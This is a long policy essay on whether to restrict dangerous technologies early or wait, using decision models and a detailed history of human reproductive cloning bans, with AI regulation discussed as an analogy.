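# Whether to restrict a dangerous technology early or wait until the threat is imminent

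## What acting early and waiting each risk

Governments restrict dangerous technologies at different points in their development. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning, which means creating a cloned embryo to bring about a birth, before anyone had done it. Some legislators now want to do the same with superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. More often the law comes late. Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that car makers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made them build cleaner ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, by the time researchers had tied asbestos to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

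People who favour early restriction compare it to preventive medicine, arguing that it is better to prevent a disease than to wait for it. Opponents reply that early restrictions are based on guesses, restrict the wrong things and cause deaths by delaying useful inventions. The two sides can disagree about when to act even if they agree on how bad the danger would be.

### Four moments for action

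A government can step in at any of four moments:

- Before the capability exists. Nobody can yet do the harmful thing, and the case for restriction rests on theory and analogy.
- At the first signs. An experiment, a near miss or a new piece of science makes the danger concrete. In the 1970s, for example, the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered how chlorofluorocarbons, gases already in use, could deplete the ozone layer.
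- When the threat is imminent, so close that little time remains to act against it.
- After harm has occurred.

Whatever a government does before the harm is preventive action.

The classic legal standard for "imminent" comes from the law of self-defence. After British forces destroyed the American ship Caroline in 1837, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that a state must show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Thomas Oakley, a retired military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) that the last chance to act can pass before a threat is imminent in this sense, for instance while an adversary builds an arsenal that will soon make it too dangerous to attack. Oakley wants a wider right to use force than the traditional view allows. One can reject that wider right but accept that waiting until a threat is imminent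 is safe only if something useful can still be done by then.

Waiting until harm has occurred is sometimes reasonable. Parson finds that regulation of ordinary pollution has lagged behind the damage and then caught up, because the damage grew gradually and each round of argument made the case for control easier to win. Parson counts this as success only where the environment does not collapse suddenly or change permanently in the meantime.

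### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who does not know whether a technology is dangerous can restrict something harmless or fail to stop something harmful. A premature restriction, adopted before anyone knows enough to target it well, blocks harmless or useful work. People then lose benefits, and some lose their lives, because a technology arrives later than it could have. If the regulator fails to stop a real danger, people lose whatever it destroys. Stricter rules reduce the risk of missing a real danger but increase the risk of restricting something harmless, and only better information reduces both.

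Some pressures bias people toward restricting a technology early, and others toward waiting. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, attributes much of the appeal of caution to loss aversion. People dislike a loss far more than they like an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the good they would miss without it. Parson describes an opposing pressure. An innovation's benefits tend to be concrete and immediate and go to particular firms and buyers, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people, so those with the most reason to lobby usually want the technology to go ahead.

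Even Sunstein, a critic of precaution, cites a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly, including asbestos, the drug DES, sulphur dioxide and the petrol additive MTBE. The collection shows that slow responses happen, but it cannot show how often, because it does not count false alarms.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why it is hard to know when to restrict a technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells one of his examples, the car. In 1908,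 designers could have altered the car with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today these problems are well known, but they are hard to fix because so many other technologies have grown up around the car that changing one means changing the rest.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and favored decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it does much damage. He also advised keeping several technical options open, so that society never depends on one.

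Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, often a lot, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some idea of what might go wrong. If people in 1908 could not have foreseen the air pollution of later decades, they also could not have known the value of monitoring for it. Croy concludes that corrigibility needs at least rough prediction, and that this is usually possible. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

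The record since 1980 mostly supports Croy. Parson reviews some forty years of risk regulation and finds the dilemma real but less severe than its strongest statements suggest. Even a very novel machine poses a familiar problem if it emits a familiar pollutant. Nuclear power, which Collingridge took as the strongest example of the dilemma, proved controllable because a few competent operators ran a few plants with several layers of safety equipment. Parson cites an estimate of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, compared with 13,200 deaths a year from coal-fired power in the United States as of 2010.

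Other cases are harder. In some, scientists have only just discovered the mechanism of harm. In others, the harm depends on how people choose to use a general-purpose tool. Some fields, such as synthetic biology and AI, have such loose boundaries that a rule based on the field's name can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. For these cases, Parson recommends controls at an earlier stage and on weaker evidence than regulators now accept, provided that regulators can loosen, tighten or redirect the controls as they learn.

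### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known answer to how weak the evidence for a restriction may be, and some versions are much stronger than others. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction but requires little else. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists went further at the Wingspread conference in 1998. In their version, authorities should take precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof.

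Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe leaves patients exposed to the disease, and a principle that forbids imposing unproven risks forbids that too. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends placing the burden of proof on firms as a way to make them research the hazards of their own products. That is a real benefit, but it does not tell the regulator how to choose when both options may kill people. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines, as listed in CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, address this problem by moving towards ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Under these guidelines, precautionary measures should be proportionate,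 based on an examination of the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, and open to review as new data arrive.

Several legal scholars have applied the precautionary principle to AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, relies on maximin, the decision-theory rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson argues that the rule suits AI because AI's future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial chance of catastrophe.

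Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, is a poor rule in general. Given one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5, maximin requires the first, even if the 5 is very unlikely. The philosopher Gardiner therefore confines it to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can estimate the likelihoods with any confidence, the people deciding care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could end unacceptably, and the threats are realistic. Extinction is plainly unacceptable. But opponents of early AI regulation can argue that the second condition isn't met, because they expect large gains, including lives saved.

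A government that accepts that it need not wait for proof still has to decide when to act. It could restrict the technology now, or prepare now and restrict it at the first signs of danger. The better choice depends on what it would learn in the meantime and what it could still do once those signs appeared.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a way to value that choice. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) models a decision about an activity whose environmental costs are uncertain and permanent. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with a tract of land that its owner can develop now, develop in a second period or leave alone. Development is irreversible, and by the second period the owner will know how much the land is worth developed and undeveloped.

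Suppose that in the second period development will turn out either 10 better or 10 worse than preservation, with equal chances. An owner who waits to learn which will develop in the good case, gaining 10, and leave the land alone in the bad case, for an average gain of 5. This gain is the option value, and a planner who looks only at averages misses it because development and preservation are equal on average. In general, option value is the expected value of the best choice made after learning minus the value of the best choice made beforehand, and it is never negative. Fisher states explicitly that postponing a decision has value only because the person who postpones it learns something.

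Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait, as Pindyck (1998) shows in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Environmental damage can be irreversible, which favours acting now, but so can the spending a policy requires, as when a power company installs scrubbers it may turn out not to need. In one of Pindyck's models, where the cost of the policy is entirely sunk (none of it can be recovered), uncertainty raises the level of damage at which a government should act. The ordinary cost-benefit threshold is multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows, so the threshold doubles at γ = 2. Pindyck also cites work by Kolstad in which the damage is permanent. If the policy has no sunk costs, faster learning calls for lower emissions at the start, but if some costs are sunk, uncertainty could call for either higher or lower initial emissions.

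Restricting a technology can also cause irreversible harm. A legislature can repeal a ban, but it cannot recover the lost years of research or bring back patients who died while a treatment was delayed. The claim that a technology's harm would be irreversible is therefore an incomplete argument for restricting it until the irreversible effects of the restriction are also considered.

### A worked example

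In a simple model that combines these factors, a danger is real with probability p and would cause a loss of L. Restriction costs C and prevents the loss with probability e if imposed early and w if imposed late. Waiting reveals whether the danger is real, so a government that waits incurs C only if it is.

The expected cost of restricting early is C + p × L × (1 − e). The expected cost of waiting is p × [C + L × (1 − w)]. Comparing them, early action is better when

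p × L × (e − w) > (1 − p) × C.

The left side is the expected harm that only early action would prevent, and the right side is the expected waste from a false alarm.

Take a 10% chance of a loss of 1,000, a restriction that costs 10, and early action that works 80% of the time.

| Policy | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
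| Restrict early (e = 80%) | 210 | 10 | 30 |
| Wait, late action works 60% of the time | 410 | 0 | 41 |
| Wait, late action works 75% of the time | 260 | 0 | 26 |

If late action works 60% of the time, the left side of the inequality is 20 and the right side is 9, so the government should act early. If late action works 75% of the time and the danger is just as likely and just as large, the left side falls to 5 and the right side is still 9, so the government should wait.

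A large danger therefore justifies early action only if late action would work enough worse than early action. If late action works just as well, the left side is zero however large L is. With these numbers, e has to exceed w by more than 9 percentage points. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.9 points. Anyone who concedes that a technology has more than a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, but still wants to wait, has to argue either that late action would be almost as good or that restriction would have large downsides.

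Maximin gives a different answer in the 75% case. It uses only the column for a real danger, where 210 is smaller than 260, so it favors early action. The result would be the same for any gap between e and w, and at any probability. Much of the disagreement between Tokson's position and a cost-benefit argument for waiting is about whether anyone should trust a figure like the 10%.

The model often overstates the case for waiting because it assumes that waiting will reveal whether the restriction is needed. Suppose waiting reveals this only with probability q, and the government otherwise restricts late without knowing. (On these numbers it should, since restricting late costs 10 and saves at least 60 in expectation.) The right side of the inequality then falls to q × (1 − p) × C. In the 75% case, waiting is still better only if q is above five ninths, or about 56%. q is close to zero when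 the first convincing evidence of a danger would be the disaster itself.

The model also leaves out how a restriction affects learning. A ban on research can prevent the experiments that would have shown the research to be harmless, leaving no grounds to lift the ban. If the figure of 10 stood for ten years of lost benefits and the ban lasts thirty, C is 30, the right side is 27, and early action is the worse choice even in the 60% case. A moratorium, or temporary halt, limits this loss if it ends on a set date, but it may never end if researchers must first prove safety and the proof needs the forbidden experiments.

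A technology's w can also change. The entrenchment Collingridge described lowers it, and preparation can raise it. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators pass rules now that take effect only when a trigger agreed in advance is observed, such as an AI model reaching a set benchmark. That would save the months or years a legislature needs to respond once the danger is visible. It would help only if somebody is measuring the trigger and can observe it while there is still time to act.

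## How human cloning came to be banned before it was possible

Calls to control cloning are much older than the laws. Breyer and Zeckhauser (1975), in *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, described scientists who wanted Congress to control genetic engineering "even before it begins", and raised the prospect of 20,000 duplicates of General Franco. Most governments did nothing until February 1997, when the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a lamb cloned from a cell of an adult ewe. By 2005 more than thirty countries had banned all forms of human cloning, according to *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a survey by The New Atlantis, a journal that favours such bans. The bans were preventive, since nobody had yet cloned a person, but most legislators had waited for the first signs of danger before acting.

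### From an adult cell to a lamb

The technique behind Dolly is somatic cell nuclear transfer. A somatic cell is any cell of the body except an egg or a sperm, and its nucleus holds a full set of chromosomes, where an egg or sperm holds half. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997), in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*, worked as follows:

1. They grew cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and cut their nutrients for five days, so that the cells stopped dividing.
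2. They took unfertilised eggs from ewes of another breed and removed the nuclei.
3. They fused a cell with each emptied egg by means of electrical pulses, which also started the egg developing as if a sperm had fertilised it.
4. They kept the reconstructed eggs in the tied-off oviducts of sheep for six days.
5. They moved the eggs that had become embryos into surrogate ewes.

The lamb is a genetic twin of the ewe that supplied the udder cell, though born years after her. To clone a person, a doctor would follow the same steps with a human egg and a woman's womb. A scientist who takes stem cells from the embryo instead of implanting it is doing research cloning, also known as therapeutic cloning. Because the two practices differ only in what happens to the embryo, legislators found it hard to ban one without taking a position on the other.

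The team also tried cells from a fetus and from an embryo:

| Donor cells | Eggs fused with a cell | Embryos placed in ewes | Live lambs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult udder | 277 | 29 | 1 |
| Fetus | 172 | 40 | 3 (one died within minutes) |
| Embryo | 385 | 87 | 4 |

Most of the failures in the first row, which people often quote as a measure of danger, were eggs that never became embryos fit to transfer. They account for most of the 276 failed attempts that Zoon (2001), an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described to Congress. Only 13 ewes received embryos made from udder cells, and the one that became pregnant gave birth to Dolly. One pregnancy is far too few to show how often a clone would be harmed. It is more worrying that, across all three cell types, the ewes lost 62% of the fetuses that had shown up on ultrasound, compared with about 6% after natural mating.

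Dolly showed that an adult mammal's cell can keep all the genetic information needed to build a whole animal, but not that the method would work in people. Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* pointed out in 1997 that it might not work in any other species. One reason to doubt it would work in humans was that a human embryo switches on its own genes at the four-to-eight-cell stage, compared with eight to sixteen cells in sheep, so a human egg would have less time to reprogram the transferred nucleus. Wilmut and colleagues also could not say what kind of cell Dolly came from. Over 90% of their culture was ordinary udder tissue, but they could not rule out a stem cell.

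Four years later scientists had cloned cows, mice, pigs and goats, which made human cloning look more feasible. The experiments also produced much better evidence of harm. Supporters of a ban in 1997 had mostly been extrapolating from one sheep, but by 2001 they had data from several species. Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist at the University of Chicago, told a House subcommittee that fewer than 3% of attempts had succeeded, cloned cows often had heart and lung problems, and cloned mice became obese (Kass, 2001, *The Ethics of Cloning*).

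### A temporary ban, proposed in ninety days

President Clinton responded on 24 February, the day the news reached the American press. In his *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro* (1997), he asked the commission, which advised the government on medical ethics, to report within ninety days. Within days he also barred federal funding for attempts to clone human beings. The funding ban changed little, because Congress had already stopped federal money for creating embryos for research and privately funded laboratories could carry on as before.

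The National Bioethics Advisory Commission published its *Recommendations of the Commission* in June. Its members agreed that trying to create a child by nuclear transfer was morally unacceptable "at this time" because the technique was not safe, but they could not agree on whether it would still be wrong if it were safe. So they proposed a federal ban with a sunset clause that would make Congress review it after three to five years. Before the ban expired, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethics. The commission also asked private clinics and researchers to refrain voluntarily from trying to create a child this way, and told legislators not to restrict the cloning of DNA, cell lines and animals.

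The commissioners wrote that "time is an ally". They expected animal experiments to show whether the method could be made safe while the public debated the other questions. Their proposal came closer than any other of the period to the moratorium discussed in the previous section, because it had an end date and allowed research that might justify lifting the restriction.

Clinton sent Congress a bill along these lines on 9 June. A draft in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council would have required the commission to advise within four and a half years on whether to keep the ban. Campaigners who wanted a broader ban objected at once. The ETC Group, then known as RAFI, complained that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety and would ban only the implanting of cloned embryos.

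### Europe's protocol and Britain's nineteen days

European governments gave a different reason for their ban. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) describes deliberately creating genetically identical human beings as contrary to human dignity, because it treats people as instruments. Better cloning techniques would not remove that objection. Nineteen countries signed the protocol on the first day, 12 January 1998, and it came into force in 2001.

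The protocol binds only states that ratify it, and not every signatory did. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Denmark signed on the first day but lists no ratification. Germany and Britain did not sign, for reasons largely unrelated to support for cloning babies. Germany considered the protocol weaker than its own law against all research on human embryos, The Independent reported that January. Britain could not sign because it had not signed the parent convention, Baroness Hayman explained for the government in Hansard, the record of Parliament. The convention prohibits creating human embryos for research, and Britain was still consulting on its research provisions.

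The Independent's report also stated, wrongly as it turned out, that British law already prohibited human reproductive cloning. A 1990 Act required a licence to work with human embryos, and the licensing authority intended to refuse any application to clone a child. But on 15 November 2001, the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer, which left both reproductive and research cloning legal and unregulated. According to spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning* (2001), which mocked the panic that followed, people feared that the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori would cross the Channel to impregnate willing women.

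The government introduced a bill on 21 November. According to the Department of Health's explanatory notes to the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, the Lords passed it in one day and the Commons in another. It became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the judgment. Under the Act, anyone who placed in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" faced up to ten years in prison. Parliament later moved the prohibition into its general law on embryos and repealed the Act.

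Britain provides evidence for both sides of the timing debate. Legislators acted early, in 1990, but their law did not cover every technique. When the gap appeared, they closed it in under three weeks, before anyone had used it. Late action can hardly be much faster, and this speed depended on an existing regulator, a parliamentary majority and near-universal agreement about the one act the bill prohibited.

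### Why Congress and the United Nations failed

In the United States, near-universal agreement against cloning babies did not produce a federal ban. Two rival bills reached the Senate in 1998, and both would have stopped the cloning of babies. The Democratic bill, from Kennedy and Feinstein, would have banned placing a cloned embryo in a womb for ten years, with a fine of $1 million, and protected research cloning. The Republican bill, from Frist and Bond, would have banned creating cloned embryos for any purpose, including research.

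Kass recounts how opponents of abortion and supporters of cloning research blocked each other. Opponents of abortion could not support a law that let scientists create embryos but made it a crime to bring them to birth. Scientists and biotechnology companies opposed the Republican bill and lobbied a dozen Republican senators not to let it come to a vote. The House passed a complete ban by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and did so again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204.

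State legislatures could each decide by local majority whether to ban cloning. In the mid-2010s The New Atlantis counted seven states, including Michigan, that banned all human cloning, and ten, including California, that banned only reproductive cloning. More than half the states had no cloning law, including Oregon, where researchers in 2013 became the first to obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos.

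The FDA claims authority over reproductive cloning under older laws on medicines, a position it set out in the *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998) after press reports that scientists were considering cloning people. Anyone who wants to try must file an investigational new drug application, as a company does before testing a new medicine on people, and the agency will not let the work begin while major safety questions remain. Zoon explained to Congress that the FDA treats cells altered outside the body and then put into a patient as both a biological product and a drug. A cloned embryo fits that category awkwardly, and Hudson and Javitt (2004) subtitled their study of the claim, *FDA Regulation of Human Reproductive Cloning*, "A Technology in Search of a Niche".

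Zoon also described the agency's role as purely scientific. If so, the FDA can stop a cloning attempt because it is dangerous but not because it is immoral, and it would have no grounds to refuse if the method became safe. The United States therefore has something like the commission's temporary ban, but without a review date or a vote in Congress.

The United Nations split in the same way. In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning. By 2003 Costa Rica had drafted a convention against all human cloning, and more than forty countries, including the United States, were backing a complete ban. Fourteen others, including Britain, China and Japan, sponsored a rival text because they wanted each state to make its own decision on research cloning. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive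 Cloning* records that in November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years and won by 80 votes to 79. Britain, China, France and Japan voted for the delay, although all four opposed cloning babies.

A year later the delegates gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration. The Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. In the United Nations (2005) summary of the debate, Britain and India objected that this could be read as calling for a total ban, while South Africa, which abstained, thought research cloning was consistent with it. The declaration is not binding, so neither reading required countries to change their laws.

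The declaration was supported by 54% of the countries taking part, though Wesley Smith, who wants a complete ban, wrote in First Things' *The Time Has Come to Outlaw Human Cloning* that the Assembly had voted "overwhelmingly" for it. Support for the narrower treaty was far wider. Singapore's delegate said all states still agreed that they should ban reproductive cloning. Britain's delegate blamed the failure on countries that would not let others permit research, and Costa Rica's blamed a small group that rejected any reference to human life.

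In both places, legislators and diplomats had acted early enough and agreed about the danger, but they failed because some of them would accept only a wider ban that also covered research cloning. This may have been sensible bargaining for opponents of research cloning, since a narrow law would have removed the most popular reason for passing a broad one.

### Arguments that would justify a ban at any date

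Kass objected that reproductive cloning is an experiment on the child, threatens the child's identity, turns procreation into manufacture, and gives parents despotic control over their children. The last three objections, if sound, would justify a ban at any time, whether before Dolly was cloned or after human cloning had proved safe.

The objection about identity is partly a prediction. Kass expected a cloned child to be constantly compared with the person they were cloned from, and to face parents who had chosen those genes for a reason. That is plausible, but there were no cloned people to study, and the commission called such psychological harms "more speculative" than the physical ones. Identical twins are the nearest evidence, but Kass dismissed them as a precedent because twins are the same age and neither is the other's parent.

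The objections about manufacture and despotism are moral judgments, so animal experiments cannot confirm or refute them. Kass argued that parents who have a child in the ordinary way accept whoever arrives, while parents who clone choose the child's whole genetic make-up in advance. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to oppose cloning permanently, as The New Atlantis does in its *Recommendations*, which calls cloning "inherently unethical". They would still need another argument to show that the law is urgent.

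Safety justifies a ban only while cloning is unsafe. In *A Rush to Caution*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein (1998) called the safety objection "transitory" and argued that it was already fading, whereas he expected religious and ethical misgivings to grow as the technique improved. Cloning became safer more slowly than he thought. As late as 2010, only about 1 to 3% of cloned animal embryos transferred to females led to live births, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*. The commission's three to five years, which Epstein described as an eternity in biotechnology, would have been too short for cloning to become safe.

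Kass thought that the safety objection might never go away. "We cannot ethically even get to know whether or not human cloning is feasible", he told Congress, since the first attempt would itself be an experiment on a child who could not consent. If so, a ban that lasts until cloning is proven safe would be permanent. But this argument would rule out any new method of reproduction, because some child must be the first born by it. In 1971 Kass had published an article on in vitro fertilisation whose title included the phrase "Unethical Experiments on the Unborn?" Doctors went ahead, and the procedure became routine. Cloning was different in 2001 because it had a terrible record in animals, and a better record could change the verdict, as the commission expected.

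### Arguments for acting early

Kass also argued that 2001 was an unusually good moment to legislate. Few people had the skill to clone, and many of them were known by name. The public did not want cloning, and the commercial interests were small. Collingridge's point about entrenchment applies to this bill, because a ban is easiest to impose before an industry and its customers exist. Kass believed that banning the cloning of babies would not sacrifice any important science or medicine.

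Low demand can also be an argument against a ban. *Cloning Freedom* (1998), a law review article opposing bans, stresses that assisted reproduction is already expensive and exhausting. It also doubts that people would keep clones for spare parts, a scenario it compares to the film *Coma*. If hardly anyone wants to clone, a ban restricts few people but also prevents little. Kass answered that even rare cloning changes a society that tolerates it. His answer returns to the moral objections, which don't depend on when a ban is passed.

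Kass's argument about enforcement depends on acting early. Once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos, he said, nobody could control what happened to them. Transferring an embryo is simple and happens in the privacy of a clinic. If the authorities discovered a cloned pregnancy, no agency would force the woman to have an abortion, and the child would be born before the courts decided the case. For these reasons Kass, who had once looked for a way to ban only reproductive cloning, came to support a ban on creating any cloned embryos.

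This is a serious reason to think that late action would work badly, but it supports a much more burdensome restriction, a ban on cloned embryos. A ban on cloning babies sacrifices almost nothing if the alarm proves false, so even a small advantage from acting early justifies it. A ban on cloned embryos could deprive patients of treatments that researchers hoped to derive from the embryos. Kass replied that adult stem cells would probably provide the same benefits. In 2001 that was a forecast about an immature field, and he was asking legislators to rely on it while telling them to distrust the forecasts of scientists who wanted to clone.

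He also relied on his own forecast that attempts to clone a person were imminent. The forecast had some basis, since the Kentucky fertility specialist Panos Zavos had announced plans to clone a child and claimed to have received thousands of e-mailed requests. But the plan was much easier to announce than to carry out. Smith, writing after 2005 and after scientists had cloned human embryos, still described the birth of a cloned baby as "a long way off".

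Epstein's alternative was "watchful waiting". He argued that the law should presume liberty until someone shows a need to restrict it, and that hasty legislation would probably do more harm than good. He did not claim that cloning should be legal for ever or that the constitution protected it. The bills of the time support his worry about drafting. One Senate bill of January 1998 would have outlawed research aimed at "creating a human embryo" by any method, which would have severely limited research on in vitro fertilisation. Kass admitted that even supporters of the Frist–Bond bill had come to think it badly drafted.

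Britain's 2001 Act is the best counterexample. Parliament wrote it in a rush, but it left laboratory research alone because it banned only placing a certain kind of embryo in a woman. This narrow scope seems to have protected research better than a slow debate would have. Epstein's policy also looks safer given the FDA's position, since an honest researcher could not lawfully start without the agency's consent. The policy offers less protection against a secretive clinic that never applies, the case Kass feared most.

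Kass and Epstein's most basic disagreement was over the burden of proof. Epstein put it on those who wanted to prohibit cloning. Kass wanted a ban because it would make advocates of cloning show that it could do some great good that nothing else could, and he added that Congress could reverse the ban if it proved a mistake. The commission's sunset clause would have made that promise credible by forcing a review. But when members of Congress reintroduced bills modelled on Feinstein's in the 2000s, they left out the expiry date. Reversing a ban under those bills would have required a new majority in Congress, which had already failed for years to agree on how to pass a ban.

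## Whether the cloning ban worked and whether it is a precedent for AI

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone. The bans may be part of the reason, but no confirmed clone has appeared in the many countries that never passed one either. A ban prevents cloning only if somebody would otherwise do it, and for most of the time since Dolly, it is doubtful that anybody was able to clone a person.

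### Announcements without babies

Several people said after 1997 that they would try to clone a human. As the Stanford law professor Henry Greely recounts in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), the physicist Richard Seed publicised his plans widely but seems to have done nothing. The fertility doctors Antinori and Zavos both said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth.

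Clonaid was founded by the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that aliens created humanity. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It did not allow independent tests on any of them, supposedly to protect the families' privacy, although comparing a child's DNA with the donor's would have shown whether the child was a clone. Most people who have looked at the claim think it was a hoax.

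Serious people found such plans believable at the time. Karpf notes in *The myth of technological inevitability* that the technology magazine WIRED regularly presented human cloning as inevitable between 1997 and 2002. Its February 2001 cover predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months. Michael Bishop, president of the biotechnology company Infigen, told the magazine that somebody was surely doing it already because it was "too bloody easy".

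### How hard it is to clone a primate

Cloning primates was extremely hard. In 2003 Scientific American reported that a University of Pittsburgh team had studied 716 cloned rhesus monkey embryos and transferred 33 of them to surrogates. The embryos lacked proteins that control how chromosomes separate when a cell divides, and the findings suggested that nobody could clone a primate, human or otherwise, with the techniques of the day. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in its attempts. In 2010 the group reported transferring 67 embryos to ten monkeys, according to The New Atlantis. Only one fetus developed a detectable heartbeat, and it was miscarried after 81 days, about halfway through a normal pregnancy.

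The first success came in China, where researchers cloned two healthy long-tailed macaques, born in late 2017, from the cells of a fetus (*Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer*, 2018). They treated each embryo with an enzyme and a drug that help to reactivate genes that are switched off in specialised cells. Liu, Cai and colleagues then cloned a monkey that had already been born (*Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, 2019). But when Liao, Zhang and colleagues used the same treatment on rhesus monkeys, they got one live birth from 484 embryos, and the infant died within a day (*Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, 2024).

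| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Surrogates that became pregnant | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus, Mitalipov's group, 2010 | 67 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells, 2018 | about 80 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, gene-edited donor, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| Rhesus, same treatment, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1 (died within a day) |
| Rhesus, new method, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

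The new method in the last row deals with the placenta, where Liao and colleagues had found many of the defects. They took the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which become the body, and put them into the outer shell of an ordinary fertilised embryo, which becomes the placenta. The resulting male was healthy and had lived for more than two years when they wrote. One birth is too few to estimate a success rate.

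If people were as easy to clone as long-tailed macaques, a clinic would need roughly 40 to 65 embryos and 10 to 13 surrogate mothers for each live baby, and about two thirds of the pregnancies would fail. If they were more like rhesus monkeys, the clinic might use a hundred surrogates and have no surviving child. Nobody knows which species humans are closer to in this respect. Cloned human embryos do worse than others even in the laboratory. In the 2013 experiments, about one in five became blastocysts, the five- or six-day-old embryos from which researchers take stem cells, compared with about half of embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

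Before 2013, according to Greely, cloned human embryos stopped dividing too early to yield stem cells, let alone a child, so the bans of the late 1990s and early 2000s prevented very little in their first decade. Biological limits are a weaker explanation for the absence of cloned children since then. When the births of cloned macaques became public, Mu-ming Poo, one of the scientists involved, told National Geographic that for primates, including humans, "the technical barrier is now broken" (*Monkey Clones Created in the Lab. Now What?*, 2018).

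### Whether anyone wanted a clone

Greely finds it strange that nobody since 2013 has announced an attempt to clone a person. The customers people used to imagine, bereaved parents and billionaires with large egos, still exist, and some of the billionaires openly pursue immortality. Companies clone dogs, livestock and polo ponies, but these are small businesses. Scientific American's *20 Years after Dolly the Sheep Led the Way* mentions a South Korean scientist who charged $100,000 to clone a pet, though demand was unclear.

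Most people with a medical reason to clone have a better option. A couple who both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, could avoid having a child with the disease by cloning one of themselves, but they could also use a sperm or egg donor, or have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Parents who need a bone marrow donor for a sick child can use embryo testing too, since about one sibling in four is a match. The New Atlantis lists these alternatives but also objects to some of them on moral grounds. Cloning is the only way to have a child with a single genetic parent, and the philosopher Allen Buchanan reports that a student told him she would consider it, if it were safe, rather than use a stranger's sperm. There is no sign that many people share her view.

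Human cloning may also have lost its appeal after 2012, when people who wanted to design children could look to CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA that promised to improve a child's genes rather than just copy someone else's.

Low demand is hard to separate from the bans, because a clinic that can't offer cloning can't find out how many customers it would have. Public disapproval also discourages people from asking for it. In a 2014 Gallup survey of 1,028 American adults, human cloning was the second least acceptable of the practices listed, after adultery.

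### What the rules did

Regulation had its clearest direct effect on Clonaid. The company ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA stopped it, and then moved to the Bahamas. A determined group could leave the country, but it would have had to find eggs, surrogates and expertise elsewhere.

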